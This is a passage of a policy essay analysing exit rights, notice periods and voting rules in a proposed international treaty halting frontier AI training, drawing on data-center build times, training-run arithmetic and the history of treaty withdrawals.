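Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, until then well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center to house them. That run would put it roughly level with the leading members, who want to be free to train above the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of such a data center on record took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free to exceed the cap by the time the outsider switched on its chips.

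If the outsider needs *B* months to build, the members take *D* months to detect this and decide how to respond, and the notice period is *N* months, the outsider has a head start of *D* + *N* − *B* months. If building and the notice period each take four months and the members react instantly, the head start is zero. If the members take two months to react, it is two months. Under MIRI's twelve-month notice period, it would be eight months even with an instant reaction.

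A head start of a few months may not matter much, because the leading members already have far more chips than any outsider and could probably catch up quickly. Finke also points out that the argument assumes the members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power. They might be able to, because ASML is in a NATO country and Taiwan, though outside Finke's agreement, has strong reasons to cooperate with Washington. If the members could cut off an outsider's supply, they would have less need for a quick exit.

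By Finke's count, four months would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's data. The NPT, New START and the Biological Weapons Convention require only three months, so four is not short for arms control. Finke's appendix mistakenly gives the NPT's notice period as six months, which makes the proposal look more unusual than it is.

### How fast companies build

The record belongs to Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024 to train its Grok models. Musk said the build took 122 days for 100,000 H100 chips, according to Fortune (2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, part of the research group's database of large data centers, dates the start of work to April 24, 2024. Epoch estimates that 25,000 H100s were in place by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, after 131 days. Finke's figure is about right for this site, but xAI put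 the chips in a former Electrolux factory, so it didn't have to construct a building.

A site with 100,000 H100s is also no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI measures data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. It puts the largest site, Colossus 2, at about 1,475,000 as of late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces the site's construction from February 28, 2025. The first 278,000 H100-equivalents came online almost eight months after that date, and the site reached about 1.1 million after fifteen and a half months.

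The company had planned to go faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) cited the company's projection of twelve months to reach one gigawatt of total power, and gave a range of one to 3.6 years for the sites in the database. By Epoch AI's later estimates, Colossus 2 took 13 to 16 months to pass one gigawatt.

Most builders take longer still, mainly because they have to wait for electricity. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, puts the construction of a shell at 18 to 24 months in most American markets and the average wait for power at four years. Meta has tried to save time by housing chips in tents in New Albany, Ohio. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* estimates that the tents took half as long to build as the site's first five buildings, which took two to three years. But Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*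 shows that at the end of August 2026, twelve tents that looked complete were still not connected to their power plants. A government that treated AI as an emergency could take the electricity from other users, so four months remains possible, though extreme.

The right notice period depends heavily on how high the cap is. Finke assumes a cap at roughly what one American data center contributes to a current frontier training run. An outsider would probably need more than a year to match the largest site from scratch, so members could accept twelve months' notice and still be free of the agreement in time if they reacted quickly. At the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, an outsider could reach the limit in about a month with only 1,000 H100s. It could put those in an existing building, so members would see no construction to warn them and would have no build time on which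 to base a notice period. Finke acknowledges that the relevant build time could be shorter if the agreement restricts smaller data centers.

Some countries outside NATO and China already have large sites. Epoch AI estimated that one in Johor, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, and projected that a site in the United Arab Emirates would have 250,000 by December and two million by 2028. If either government took control of the chips and decided to train its own frontier model on them, it could start almost at once, and even four months' notice would be too long. But OpenAI is the intended user of the Emirati site, which would give Washington a good deal of influence over it.

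### Why the remaining members would want longer

Finke's calculation covers only members that leave because of an outsider. But the clause is self-judging, so a member could also use it because it lost a vote or wanted to get ahead of the others. The remaining members would then want as much notice as possible, since in 1993 three months was barely enough to get North Korea to suspend its exit.

Another frontier state can defend itself simply by giving notice too. If the United States gave notice on March 1 and China on March 8, China would be free of the treaty one week after the United States, whether the period was four months or twelve. A longer period therefore does little to help a rival keep pace, but it gives both governments more time to call off the race. Members with few chips have the most to gain from that time, since they could not win a race and would be exposed to its consequences.

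The members could also try to lengthen breakout time. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, argues that an AI pause should keep even a well-funded team at least two to three years away from dangerous AI. The idea is based on the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. The proposed margin is wide because existing models speed up work on their successors, which makes progress hard to predict. If the real figure turned out to be one year instead of three, slow institutions would still have time to react. Governments could get that margin by limiting how many chips anyone may hold and deleting the most capable models.

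If the breakout time were two or three years, the choice between four and twelve months' notice would matter fairly little. But limits on chips would bind only the members and make it easier for an outsider to catch up, the outcome Finke wants to guard against.

A treaty could reconcile these interests with two notice periods. A member could leave on four months' notice if inspectors or satellite images confirmed that an outsider was building a data center above a set size, and on twelve months' notice for any other reason. Large data centers are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, so a member that gave notice when the roof went on could usually leave before then. The method would work less well for a converted factory like Colossus 1, which has no new roof to see. Members would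 also argue about sites close to the set size, because the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

### How long a training run takes

Suppose a state leaves an AI halt with 100,000 H100s and wants to perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times MIRI's cap. Assume each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical speed at the precision developers commonly use for training.

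- All the chips together perform 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.
- The run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

This assumes that the chips are installed, powered, connected and all used for this one run. It also assumes that the state's researchers have the data and code ready and succeed on the first attempt. Real projects also need time for smaller experiments beforehand and for further training and testing afterward.

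The length of the run is inversely proportional to the number of chips. With 10,000 H100s, it would take about 290 days. Colossus 2 could in principle finish it in two days, although coordinating so many chips would waste more of their capacity. China is closer to the example. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, or roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

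A run of 10^26 operations would not by itself produce anything new, since the largest runs of 2025 were already about five times that size. If a dangerous system needed ten times as much computation as those runs, or 5 × 10^27 operations, the state with 100,000 H100s would need about four years, and Colossus 2 a little over three months. Better methods would shorten both times. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, two years of research would cut the state's time for a 10^26 run from 29 days to about three. Finke's cap would allow that research.

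A state may also have to prepare before it can train. Its chips might be in storage, or its research teams might have broken up during the halt. The table shows the number of days from giving notice to finishing the run of 10^26 operations, under a four-month (122-day) notice period. The times for installing chips come from Colossus 1 and the first phase of Colossus 2, and the six months for research is only an illustration.

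| Position when the state gives notice | Preparation needed | Total if it may not prepare during notice | Total if it may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed, researchers ready | 0 days | 151 days | 151 days |
| Chips in storage, building available | 131 days | 282 days | 160 days |
| Chips in storage, new site needed | 233 days | 384 days | 262 days |
| Chips installed, research takes six months to restart | 183 days | 334 days | 212 days |

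If the treaty forbids preparation, the state has to wait out the notice period, then prepare, then do the training run. If the treaty allows it, the state can prepare while it waits, so the total is the training run plus either the notice period or the preparation, whichever is longer. In the last three rows, preparation would take more than four months, so four months' notice gives the other states no extra time. Twelve months' notice would bring all four totals in the last column to 394 days. If the state had to manufacture new chips first, the delay could last years.

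### Preparing during the notice period

A departing state must obey the treaty's prohibitions until its exit takes effect, but it can prepare in ways the treaty does not forbid. If the treaty capped only training computation, the state could lawfully install chips, test methods on small models, sign power contracts, hire researchers and collect training data. Other members might complain that these preparations violate the duty to perform a treaty in good faith, under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention. The complaint would be hard to sustain if the text permitted each step, as the Washington treaty permitted Japan to design the *Yamato*.

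A high cap would also let the state train a model up to the limit during the notice period, save it, and resume training once its withdrawal took effect. MIRI's draft reduces this problem by setting a lower limit on further training of existing models.

Finke recognizes the same difficulty with a fixed expiry date. AI developers who were confident that members would not renew the agreement could spend its last months preparing, and members might have to extend the restrictions to cover preparation, which would make them harder to enforce. This also applies to a notice period. A ban on new chip installations after notice would be fairly easy to check, because the equipment is large and needs a lot of power, but research would be much harder to check, because researchers can do a lot with small experiments and ordinary computers.

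Continued monitoring matters even more than limits on preparation. If a state with 100,000 installed H100s shut out inspectors, it could finish four runs of 10^26 operations in four months while the other members believed they still had time.

Remote observation could replace only part of what inspectors do. Epoch AI could tell which buildings were operating at Meta's site in Ohio because infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of six tents, and the nearby power plant was running at about 69% of capacity. But neither drone video nor satellite images can show what the chips are doing.

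Small sites are harder to find. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post summarizing a 2026 paper, estimates that enforcement probably fails below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if nobody is hiding them. A hidden site of that size would need more than twice Finke's notice period to perform 10^26 operations, but it could exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 in about three days.

The treaty could therefore pause the notice period whenever the departing state keeps inspectors out. A government that excluded them for two months would have to wait two months longer to leave lawfully. The pause would not physically prevent it from training, but it would remove any advantage in giving notice before closing the data centers to inspectors.

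## Does the right to leave make the voting rule irrelevant?

Governments negotiating an AI halt would probably spend months arguing over the lifting rule. If any frontier state that lost a vote could simply leave and start training, that effort might be wasted. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Any party may leave the treaty.
2. A state that loses a vote on lifting the halt leaves whenever leaving pays.
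3. If one frontier state leaves and resumes training, the halt is over in practice.

If all three hold, the halt lasts only as long as every frontier state wants it to, whether the treaty requires a simple majority, nine votes out of twelve or consensus. The ABM Treaty fits the argument well, since the United States left when Russia refused to amend it.

Each premise is partly true. But leaving takes time and costs something, so the lifting rule still has some effect.

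### How far the premises hold

All the AI proposals that contain withdrawal terms let a state leave, though MIRI's draft would take the state's chips first. Negotiators could also omit the clause, and whether they do may depend on the voting rule they choose. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, compares the founding charters of 264 international organizations created between 1944 and 2014. A withdrawal clause appears in 41% of the charters that require unanimity, 57% of those with majority voting and 77% of those that give some members more votes than others. The gap between unanimous and other voting remained after controlling for the organizations' size, subject and balance of power.

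Daßler and colleagues explain this as insurance. A government that expects to be outvoted asks for a right to leave before it joins, while a government with a veto needs one less. The European Union had given up most national vetoes by the time it expanded eastward, and the countries about to join successfully demanded a right to leave.

An AI halt would reverse this logic. In most organizations, a veto protects a member from new policies that it dislikes. Under a halt, the existing policy is the ban on training, so a consensus rule protects the governments that want to keep the ban. A government that wants to train can't use its veto to lift the ban, so it must persuade every other member or leave. The United States and China would therefore care most about a withdrawal clause under consensus, the rule under which other organizations are least likely to have one.

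The 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court makes it unusually easy for outvoted states to leave. A member normally has to give a year's notice, but Daßler and colleagues point out that one outvoted on an amendment can leave at once. If an AI halt had the same provision, its voting rule would be almost irrelevant.

It is almost a truism that an outvoted state leaves when it would be better off outside the treaty, so the important question is how often that happens. Governments sometimes accept defeat for a very long time. Japan stayed in the International Whaling Commission for 33 years under a moratorium it opposed. It had ways to make membership bearable, including a permit system under which it kept catching whales for what it called research.

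Whether one exit would end the halt depends on who leaves and on what the others lose by staying. Helfer distinguishes treaties whose benefits members can keep to themselves from treaties whose benefits reach everyone. A state that leaves a trade agreement loses its lower tariffs, which is usually enough to keep it in. A state that leaves a treaty protecting the ozone layer still benefits from that protection, which the remaining members pay for. An AI halt is mostly the second kind. The departing state would benefit from its rivals' restraint without exercising any, and would also gain a lead over them.

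The United States and China would probably not tolerate each other's withdrawal, so the halt would very likely end if either left. They might tolerate withdrawal by a country several years behind in AI, at least while they looked for ways to cut off its supply of chips.

### When leaving pays

A simple model shows how much influence the lifting rule keeps. It is only an illustration, and the gains and costs are in arbitrary units. For a state that has just lost a vote:

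- *w* is the number of months until it expects a later vote to lift the halt.
- *n* is the notice period in months.
- *g* is its gain from each month of resuming early.
- *c* is the total cost of leaving, including sanctions, lost trade and damaged relations.

The state has to wait *n* months after giving notice. It can then train for *w* − *n* months before the halt would have ended anyway. The state gains by leaving if (*w* − *n*)*g* exceeds *c*.

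Suppose *w* is 36, *n* is 12, *g* is 5 and *c* is 60. Leaving gains (36 − 12) × 5 = 120 and costs 60, for a net gain of 60. If the state's rivals resume too, it no longer builds a lead over them, and *g* might fall to 1. Leaving then gains 24 and still costs 60, for a net loss of 36. If the state expects the halt to end in ten months, the 12-month notice period would outlast the halt and leaving would gain nothing.

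The state breaks even when *w* equals *n* + *c*/*g*, which is 24 months if rivals hold back and 72 months if they follow. If the members are likely to lift the halt sooner, the state does better to wait for the vote.

The lifting rule therefore affects exit by setting the waiting time, *w*. The table assumes that a stricter rule means a longer wait, and that the state gives notice immediately if leaving is to its advantage. The waiting times in the table are invented.

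| Lifting rule | Expected wait (*w*) | Net gain from leaving if rivals hold back | Months until the state can train | Net gain from leaving if rivals follow | Months until the state can train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 10 | None | 10 | None | 10 |
| Two-thirds | 22 | −10 | 22 | −50 | 22 |
| Three-quarters | 36 | 60 | 12 | −36 | 36 |
| Consensus | 120 | 480 | 12 | 48 | 12 |

A stricter voting rule lengthens the halt only up to a point. If rivals would not follow the state out of the treaty, a two-thirds rule keeps it from training for 22 months, but under a three-quarters rule it leaves after 12. If rivals would follow, the state stays for the full 36 months under the three-quarters rule. A consensus rule fails in both cases, because the state would accept almost any consequence of leaving to avoid a ten-year wait.

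Drafters could respond by lengthening the notice period or raising the cost of leaving, *c*. Under the three-quarters rule, with rivals holding back, keeping the state in would require a notice period of 24 months or a cost of 120. Schmidt's findings suggest that ordinary diplomatic damage would supply only a small part of that cost. MIRI's penalties would raise *c* and also remove most of *g*, since a state without chips gains little from being free to train. But the penalties work only if the state submits to them.

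The most important number is *g*, and governments would disagree about it more than about anything else. A government that thinks the next generation of models could escape human control would put *g* below zero and stay in the halt even if leaving carried no penalty. A government that thinks the first country to build such a system will dominate the rest would put *g* extremely high. For that government, *c*/*g* is close to zero and the halt lasts only as long as the notice period, whatever the lifting rule, so the irrelevance argument is nearly correct.

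If either the United States or China gave notice of withdrawal, the other would probably follow, since it could quickly give notice too. A government might still expect to gain a lead if it had found better training methods during the halt and thought its rival hadn't.

Beijing might also leave out of fear. If it expects Washington to give notice soon, it has to compare the loss of 36 with the loss from falling behind, which could be much larger. Both governments might then leave even though each would have preferred that both stay.

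A real government would not know *w* in advance either. It could give notice as a precaution and revoke it if the members lifted the halt first, as Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows. Much of the diplomatic damage would probably come later, so giving notice early might keep the option open with little harm.

### What leaving cannot do

Withdrawal helps a state that wants to train but not one that wants the halt to continue, because leaving the treaty doesn't stop anyone else from training.

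Suppose twelve states belong to a halt that a simple majority can lift, and seven of them vote to lift it. The five that voted against may leave, but they would gain nothing by leaving. They could keep a halt among themselves, but it would be almost worthless if the United States and China were both in the majority. If lifting the halt had required nine votes, the same five states would have kept it in force.

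For a country without large data centers, the lifting rule is therefore the most valuable part of the treaty. It can stop a majority from lawfully ending the halt for everyone, though it cannot stop a determined frontier state from leaving. Such a country would want a strict rule, but judging by the model, a very strict one could leave it with no halt at all.

A frontier state also gains more from winning a vote than from leaving. The members could lift the halt in steps and keep the inspections, so each would know how far the others had gone. A state that withdraws faces the consequences of leaving and may no longer know what is happening in its rivals' data centers. So even a government that is sure it wants to train has reason to spend some time looking for votes.

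When a state that wants to lift the halt leaves the treaty, it becomes harder for the remaining supporters to win the vote. Suppose that lifting the halt requires three-quarters of the twelve members, and that eight vote for it, one fewer than they need. One of the eight then leaves. Three-quarters of eleven is 8.25, so lifting the halt still takes nine votes, but only seven states now support it. They are two votes short instead of one, which gives them a reason to leave too.

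### A threat in place of an exit

In *Exit and voice* (2008), the economist Albert Hirschman explains that people in an unsatisfactory relationship can leave it (exit) or try to improve it through communication (voice). Voting in a treaty body is a form of voice. A government that leaves gives up its voice, but the others may listen more carefully to one that can credibly threaten to leave.

In the model, the outvoted state could shorten the halt by threatening to leave. With *g* at 5, it gains by leaving if it would otherwise wait 36 months, but only breaks even if the wait is 24. It can therefore offer to stay if the others agree to lift the halt at month 24. If they refuse, it can leave and be free to train at month 12. Governments that want the longest possible halt should accept the offer, even though they have the votes to insist on 36 months.

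Any frontier state that would gain by leaving has an informal veto over continuing the halt beyond month 24, even if the treaty requires nine votes to lift it. If rivals would follow and *g* is only 1, a threat to leave is a bluff, because leaving would make the state worse off by 36.

Consensus makes such a bargain harder to reach, because every member would have to agree to the earlier date. One government could refuse and cause the exit that all the others wanted to avoid.

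States may never need to threaten to leave. In the model by Daßler and colleagues, everyone knows what the others stand to gain, so the majority avoids pushing the minority far enough to make it leave. Members of an AI halt could likewise vote for a date that the leading powers would accept. The withdrawal clause could therefore affect the vote even if no state withdrew.

A country that could not train a frontier model cannot make a comparable threat. The other members would lose little if it left, and some might prefer to have one fewer vote to win. The Netherlands could demand concessions because it controls ASML's export licenses, but it would control them whether or not it stayed in the treaty.

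#### Threats that worked and threats that failed

The United States put pressure on two United Nations agencies by leaving them and withdrawing its funding. It left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, in 1984. According to Helfer, it wanted both organizations to change their behavior and rejoined after they had done so. It returned to the labor organization in 1980 but to UNESCO only in 2003.

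Two powerful members can do more by leaving together. At the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks in the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities ratified the agreement that created the World Trade Organization and withdrew from the old GATT, which had given developing countries special benefits. As Helfer recounts, this forced those countries to accept the new agreement as a single package if they wanted its benefits. The United States and China could do something similar to an AI halt with many members by giving notice together and offering the others a new treaty with a much higher training cap.

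A threat to leave is weaker when the other members can do without the state making it. Helfer reports that by 2005, whaling states had left or threatened to leave the whaling convention more than a dozen times. The moratorium stayed in place despite this.

A state can leave a treaty and rejoin on better terms, as Iceland did with the whaling convention. It withdrew in 1992, helped found a rival commission for the North Atlantic, and returned in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. A reservation is a statement by which a joining state exempts itself from part of a treaty. A government outvoted under an AI halt could try the same thing, rejoining with a reservation that exempted its data centers from the cap. Drafters can prevent this by prohibiting reservations.

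Helfer expects threats of exit to be most common when states all want some shared rule but disagree about which one. Governments that share airspace, for example, need their controllers to use a common language, even if each would prefer its own. None of them gains by quietly ignoring the rule, so a dissatisfied state has to announce that it will leave and hope the others change the rule first.

An AI halt would partly fit this description. Governments might agree that an unrestrained race is the worst outcome and disagree only about when to lift the halt, which leaves room for a bargain during the notice period. But a government could also gain a lot by cheating on a halt, which isn't true of the choice of a language, and it could negotiate over the date while training in secret.

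#### Protection for the outvoted

Daßler and colleagues see withdrawal rights mainly as protection for weak members, by which they mean members that can expect to be outvoted. These may include rich countries with unusual preferences. Suppose membership is worth 10 to such a state, and leaving without a legal right to do so would bring a further loss of 4. In their model, the majority can then impose policies that harm the state by up to 14 before it leaves. The limit is 10 if the state may leave freely and zero if it has a veto.

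The right to leave would be useful to a small country in an AI halt if, for instance, the leading powers began to use inspections for industrial espionage. It would not win the country any votes, but it would limit how badly the others could treat it. The penalties in MIRI's draft would weaken this protection.

The result changes for a state that gains by breaking away while the others remain bound. If that gain is 6, the majority can impose a burden of at most 8 on a state with no right to leave, and at most 4 on a state that has one. Even without that right, the temptation to leave limits what the majority can impose, so Daßler and colleagues conclude that the majority may not need to offer the state an exit clause or a veto to get it to join.

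A frontier state would be in that position, and its informal veto would come mainly from its chips and expertise. A withdrawal clause strengthens that veto by making departure lawful and easier. Removing the clause would make leaving harder, but the state could still threaten to leave.

### Easy exit and firm commitments

If exit gives the leading powers so much influence, drafters may want to make it as hard as possible. They would then face the trade-off that Helfer describes. Easy exit brings in more members and deeper commitments, but it also invites opportunism and discourages reliance on the treaty.

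Some American senators might accept a cap below the size of existing models if the United States could leave the treaty on six months' notice. If the country could never leave, the same senators might demand a cap so high that it restricted nobody for years. The treaty with the easier exit could therefore slow AI development more while it lasted.

But if governments don't rely on an AI halt to last, that could itself be dangerous. A government that expected a rival to leave would keep its companies' training teams together, store training data and hold chips in reserve, whereas one that trusted the halt might let its companies break up those teams and use their chips to serve customers. Those precautions would shorten the wary government's breakout time, which would make its rivals more nervous and give them reason to do the same.

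Helfer notes that a strict exit clause can also discourage states from joining if they are not serious about complying. That is useful when the treaty can work without those states, but an AI halt would lose its purpose if it kept out the United States or China.

Governments can also insure themselves by limiting a treaty's subject or keeping its duration short. In his chapter on flexibility, Helfer cites the point that such treaties have less need for other safeguards. A government might accept a strict exit clause for three years even if it would refuse one of unlimited duration. But the members would then have to renew the halt every three years, which could be difficult, as the expiry of New START suggests.

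### Barring exit altogether

In a study of the ozone treaties, the legal scholar John Setear took the opposite view from Helfer. He argued that states cooperate more reliably when they expect to keep dealing with one another, so any limit on leaving is useful and a complete bar is presumably best. This argument seems stronger for a halt, because each frontier state would restrain itself only if it expected the others to do the same.

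Helfer replies that Setear considers only a treaty already in force, with every relevant state a member. At earlier stages, a bar on leaving may deter states from joining. But Helfer accepts that such a bar can work for a treaty that benefits everyone and needs only a few members. The example is the 2003 convention on the marine environment of the Caspian Sea, which could enter into force only when all five coastal countries had ratified it. The drafters removed a withdrawal clause so that none could leave alone.

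An AI halt among a handful of frontier states could follow the same plan. Each would know before it was bound that all the others had joined and that none had a right to leave. But no Caspian country could gain a decisive advantage over the others by polluting the sea, which weakens the comparison.

The main objection is that states under enough pressure leave anyway. Germany, Italy and Japan lawfully withdrew from the League of Nations in the 1930s. Helfer thinks these withdrawals partly explain why the United Nations Charter has no withdrawal clause. Leaving the clause out did not keep every member in, and Schwelb (1967), in *Withdrawal from the United Nations the Indonesian Intermezzo*, writes that the omission caused "uncertainty, confusion and controversy".

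The United Nations' *Indonesia* records that the country announced its withdrawal from the UN by letter on January 20, 1965. President Sukarno was protesting against Malaysia's election to the Security Council. In September 1966, after General Suharto had taken power from Sukarno, the government said by telegram that it would "resume full cooperation", and its delegates were back in the General Assembly nine days later. The return was easy because the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, so Indonesia didn't have to apply for membership again. But the return followed a change of government, and there is little sign that the legal position caused it.

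The World Health Organization had a similar experience on a larger scale. *The World Health Organization (WHO)*, a chapter in the United Nations yearbook for 1948–49, reports that the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia announced in February 1949 that they no longer considered themselves members. Bulgaria followed in November. The WHO still counted all four among its 68 members because it had no withdrawal clause.

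More governments left the following year. Their main complaint, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*, was that the WHO had failed to spread medical technology. Poland objected that the organization had been unable to buy it an extractor used in making penicillin and had not challenged the United States about this. *World Health Organization* (1950) counts Poland as the tenth member to announce that it was leaving. That year's assembly refused to accept the resignations and asked the governments to reconsider.

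The Soviet Union announced its return only in July 1955, two years after Stalin's death (Press Association's *World Health Organisation*). For more than six years, the WHO had a legal claim to Soviet membership, but the Soviet Union did not participate.

UNESCO responded to walkouts by Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia in the 1950s by adding a withdrawal clause to its constitution. The United States proposed the clause and used it three decades later.

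A bar on leaving may also encourage cheating. In the first example above, open withdrawal was worth 60 to the outvoted state. Suppose it could instead train at a small hidden site from the first month, for a gain of 2 a month and an expected penalty of 30. Over 36 months, cheating would be worth 72 − 30 = 42, so the state prefers to leave openly. If the treaty barred withdrawal and unlawful exit brought heavier sanctions, cheating could become its best choice. The other members would then lose the warning that a public notice gives.

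A 1984 laboratory experiment that Helfer describes offers some support for this concern. Researchers had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do worse if everyone cheats, and let them leave for a fixed payment. The researchers expected cooperative players to leave more often because they earned less, but cheaters left in greater numbers. Governments have much more at stake than the players did, but the result suggests that the option to leave can draw away members who would otherwise stay and cheat.

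The case for barring exit is strongest when a halt has few members, each of them is essential, and inspectors can reliably detect secret training. Under those conditions, a state barred from leaving could not easily cheat instead, and each government's promise is worth more because the others cannot lawfully abandon theirs. Helfer's position is stronger when inspections are weak or governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Many governments would then refuse to sign without a right to leave, and a state that left openly would be less dangerous than one that trained in secret.

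Barring withdrawal would also make the rule for lifting the halt more important. Under consensus, a frontier state that wanted to train could neither leave lawfully nor expect to win a vote, so it would have a strong incentive to break the treaty. A two-thirds rule would give it a realistic chance of ending the halt by persuading other governments. Drafters who want to bar withdrawal therefore need a lifting rule under which the leading powers can expect to win a vote eventually.
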